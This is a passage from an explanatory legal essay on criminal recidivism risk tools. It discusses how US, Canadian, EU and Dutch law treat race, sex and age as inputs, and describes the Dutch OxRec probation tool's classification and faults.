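None of the differences was statistically significant. Nguyen and colleagues still conclude that a comparison should take account of age and sex but ignore race. That conclusion comes from their legal and policy arguments, because the ratings do not distinguish race from age and sex. The largest difference was for age, and had it been significant, the experiment's logic would have counted it as a reason to exclude age.

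The participants' written comments are more informative, though only 13 mentioned race. Of those, 11 called the different ratings unfair and gave race no weight. Of the 66 that mentioned age, 41 used it to explain why the ratings were fair, often saying that a younger person is less mature or has more years left to offend.

On a separate question about which facts a model should use, 91.5% of participants supported criminal history, 35.5% age, 17.5% sex and 6.0% race. The order of the last three matches the three levels of scrutiny, but most participants would have left out each of these attributes. They might have answered differently after reading about the effects on accuracy, as people did in the survey by Nyarko and colleagues.

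### Whether a principle supports the line

One possible principle is that age and sex affect offending and race does not. Young people are still maturing, and men have committed more violence than women for as long as officials have kept records. By contrast, Nguyen and colleagues cite research on adolescents in which community disadvantage explained the link between race and violence. This is a good reason not to treat race as a cause. But courts do not require other predictors to be causes. A past arrest can help forecast the next offence without causing it. And if much of the difference between men and women also comes from how society treats them, a strict causal test might exclude sex too.

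The history of racial subordination explains more. Americans have long used the claim that Black men are dangerous to justify mistreating them, and the claim that men in general are dangerous has no comparable history. But a rule designed to prevent subordination would presumably let a state use race to help Black defendants, and current law rarely allows that. Strict scrutiny also protects white people, and the ruling in *Craig v. Boren* benefited men.

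Everyone who lives long enough reaches old age, which is a reason to worry less about distinctions based on age. This was part of the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Massachusetts Board of Retirement v. Murgia* (1976), when it upheld a law that made state police officers retire at 50. The same reasoning doesn't explain the legal treatment of sex, because most people's sex never changes.

The three levels don't follow from a single principle. All of these considerations weigh against using race, while most of them support allowing age, so the law's treatment of both is fairly easy to defend. The case for sex is less clear, which may be why the states disagree about it.

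### Using race to make a tool more accurate

Quijano counted race against Buck. A group-aware model might instead lower some Black defendants' scores, for instance because police make more arrests for the same conduct in their neighbourhoods. In her 2020 article *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Deborah Hellman argues that using race to improve accuracy is not necessarily disparate treatment, the legal term for treating someone differently because of a protected attribute.

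Hellman starts from the fact that courts do not apply strict scrutiny every time officials take account of race, such as when they record it in the census. So a court would have to ask how a tool uses race. Hellman thinks racial tracks, which use race only to weight other facts, may fall outside the prohibition. Purves and Davis object that race alone can still determine a defendant's label, and this objection is also a legal problem for her.

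The Supreme Court made her position harder to defend in *SFFA v. Harvard* (2023), which ended race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The majority said that universities may not use race as a stereotype or as a negative. It named only two interests that its cases had accepted as compelling outside higher education: remedying specific past discrimination that broke the law, and preventing imminent danger in prisons, such as a race riot. Making risk scores more accurate does not clearly fit either. The Court also criticised the universities' racial categories as too crude, because "Asian", for example, covers people from very different countries. A risk model that used these categories would also average over those differences.

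Defenders of group-aware tools can answer that low-risk labels are not scarce the way university places are, but that difference matters only if nobody's score rises. A tool with separate racial tracks would therefore probably fail in today's Supreme Court. Yang and Dobbie's method, which fits a model with race and then gives everyone the same value for race, has a better chance because defendants with the same record get the same score. But the designers still use race to choose the weights, and the Court has not ruled on that.

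Federal policy has also reduced the pressure to correct group-blind tools. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars racial discrimination by organisations that receive federal money, including many police and corrections departments. For decades, Justice Department regulations also covered disparate impact, which occurs when a practice harms one race more without adequate justification, whatever its purpose. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to make enforcing disparate-impact rules a low priority, and in December 2025 the Justice Department repealed those parts of its Title VI regulations. Enforcement already depended largely on the government, because a 2001 Supreme Court decision had stopped private citizens from suing under those rules.

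Intentional discrimination remains illegal, and state laws still apply. California requires public reporting on its pretrial tools' risk levels and accuracy, broken down by race and gender, and Illinois prohibits discrimination by race, gender, education, socioeconomic status or neighbourhood in its statewide tool. But in other states, a county whose tool has unequal error rates now has less reason under federal law to correct them and faces greater legal risk if it uses race to do so.

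### Canada's duty to check a tool by group

Canadian law has moved towards requiring officials to consider group differences. Jeffrey Ewert, who is Métis (one of Canada's Indigenous peoples) and had spent more than 30 years in federal prisons, challenged five tools that the prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Their developers had built and tested them mainly on non-Indigenous people, and no research had confirmed that they worked for Indigenous prisoners.

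Ewert won a partial victory at the Supreme Court of Canada in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018). A statute requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that its information about prisoners is accurate. Seven of the nine judges held that the service had broken this duty, because it had known for years about possible cultural bias in its tests, could have studied the problem, and had done nothing. The other two thought the statute required only accurate records of test scores.

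All nine judges rejected Ewert's constitutional claims. He had not shown that the tools overestimated Indigenous prisoners' risk or led to harsher treatment, and nobody knew whether they did, partly because the research was missing. The statutory duty helped him because it required the organisation that had the data to investigate, without him having to prove bias first.

The majority wrote that the prison service must abandon the assumption that treating all offenders the same way treats them fairly. The ruling did not order separate tools for Indigenous prisoners, though this reasoning could support them. It required the service to find out whether its tools were accurate for a particular group, which is an explanatory use of group membership. The Wisconsin court had also noted the lack of a local validation study, but it required only a warning to judges.

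### The EU AI Act and the Dutch probation tool

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, bans AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely by profiling them or assessing their personality. Nguyen and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude in their review that the Act bans recidivism tools and probably rules out race, sex and age as inputs. The Act classes other tools that help law enforcement assess the risk of offending as high-risk. Agencies may use these tools, subject to requirements on data quality, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. An amendment in 2026 postponed those requirements to 2 December 2027.

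The Act also lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This exception to data protection rules makes it easier to audit a tool, but it does not settle whether discrimination law allows a model to score people by ethnicity.

The Dutch probation service's OxRec tool shows how these rules might work in practice. Its developers fitted it to records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners, and Dutch probation officers began using it in 2018 to advise courts. The Dutch Justice and Security Inspectorate reviewed it in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms", 2026) and classed it as high-risk rather than banned. OxRec seems at first to meet the definition of a banned system, because it predicts crime by profiling people, but a probation officer makes the final assessment using other information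 too. Writing before the 2026 amendment, the inspectorate expected most of the duties to apply to OxRec only from August 2030, because the tool was already in use.

That classification depends on officers exercising real judgement. In 2023 and 2024 their assessments matched OxRec's category in 78% of cases. They might often have reached the same view alone, but they had heard in a training podcast that their judgement was no more reliable than tossing a coin. The software also showed them the score just before prompting them for their conclusion.

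It is also uncertain whether OxRec is an AI system. Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* ("What falls under the AI Act?"), note that it uses a regression method from the 1970s. People chose the model's variables and structure, and the data determined only the weights. The inspectorate counts this as AI, which they find plausible but not certain. The inspectorate decided that three tools for sex offenders were not AI, because people had devised their scoring rules. A checklist can therefore fall outside the Act even if it affects a defendant's liberty as much as a statistical model does.

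The Dutch made much the same choice about group membership as most American states. The original tool used migration background as an input, but the probation service removed it because distinguishing people directly by ethnicity would violate the Dutch constitution. The service kept age and sex as inputs.

The way it did so resembles Yang and Dobbie's method. Everyone gets 30.75% of the original weight for a migration background, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had one. The inspectorate objects that this causes errors for individuals, and says the developers should have refitted the whole model without the variable. Refitting would probably improve the predictions, but it would also let other inputs act as proxies for migration background, which Yang and Dobbie's method is meant to prevent.

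The inspectorate is also concerned about such proxies. OxRec uses income and a neighbourhood score, both of which the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers likely proxies for race or nationality. Dutch law allows them only under strict conditions, including evidence that they substantially improve the tool. When the law professor Gijs van Dijck raised the problem in 2020, the probation service replied that the neighbourhood score hardly affected the results. That reply weakens the case for keeping the score, since an input with almost no effect is unlikely to improve the tool much. In answers published by the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the government said the probation service was investigating possible discrimination in the tool.

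OxRec's most basic faults were unrelated to ethnicity. Programmers had swapped the formulas for prisoners and for people not in prison, and had entered the wrong weight for drug problems. Officers also had no way to record a serious mental illness, so the tool treated everyone as if they had none. The inspectorate simulated the possible combinations of inputs and estimated that OxRec put people in the wrong category for general reoffending about 21% of the time, usually one that was too low. These faults went unnoticed for about seven years. The probation service later stopped using OxRec, and the government said in 2026 that it aimed to bring the tool back once all the improvements were made.
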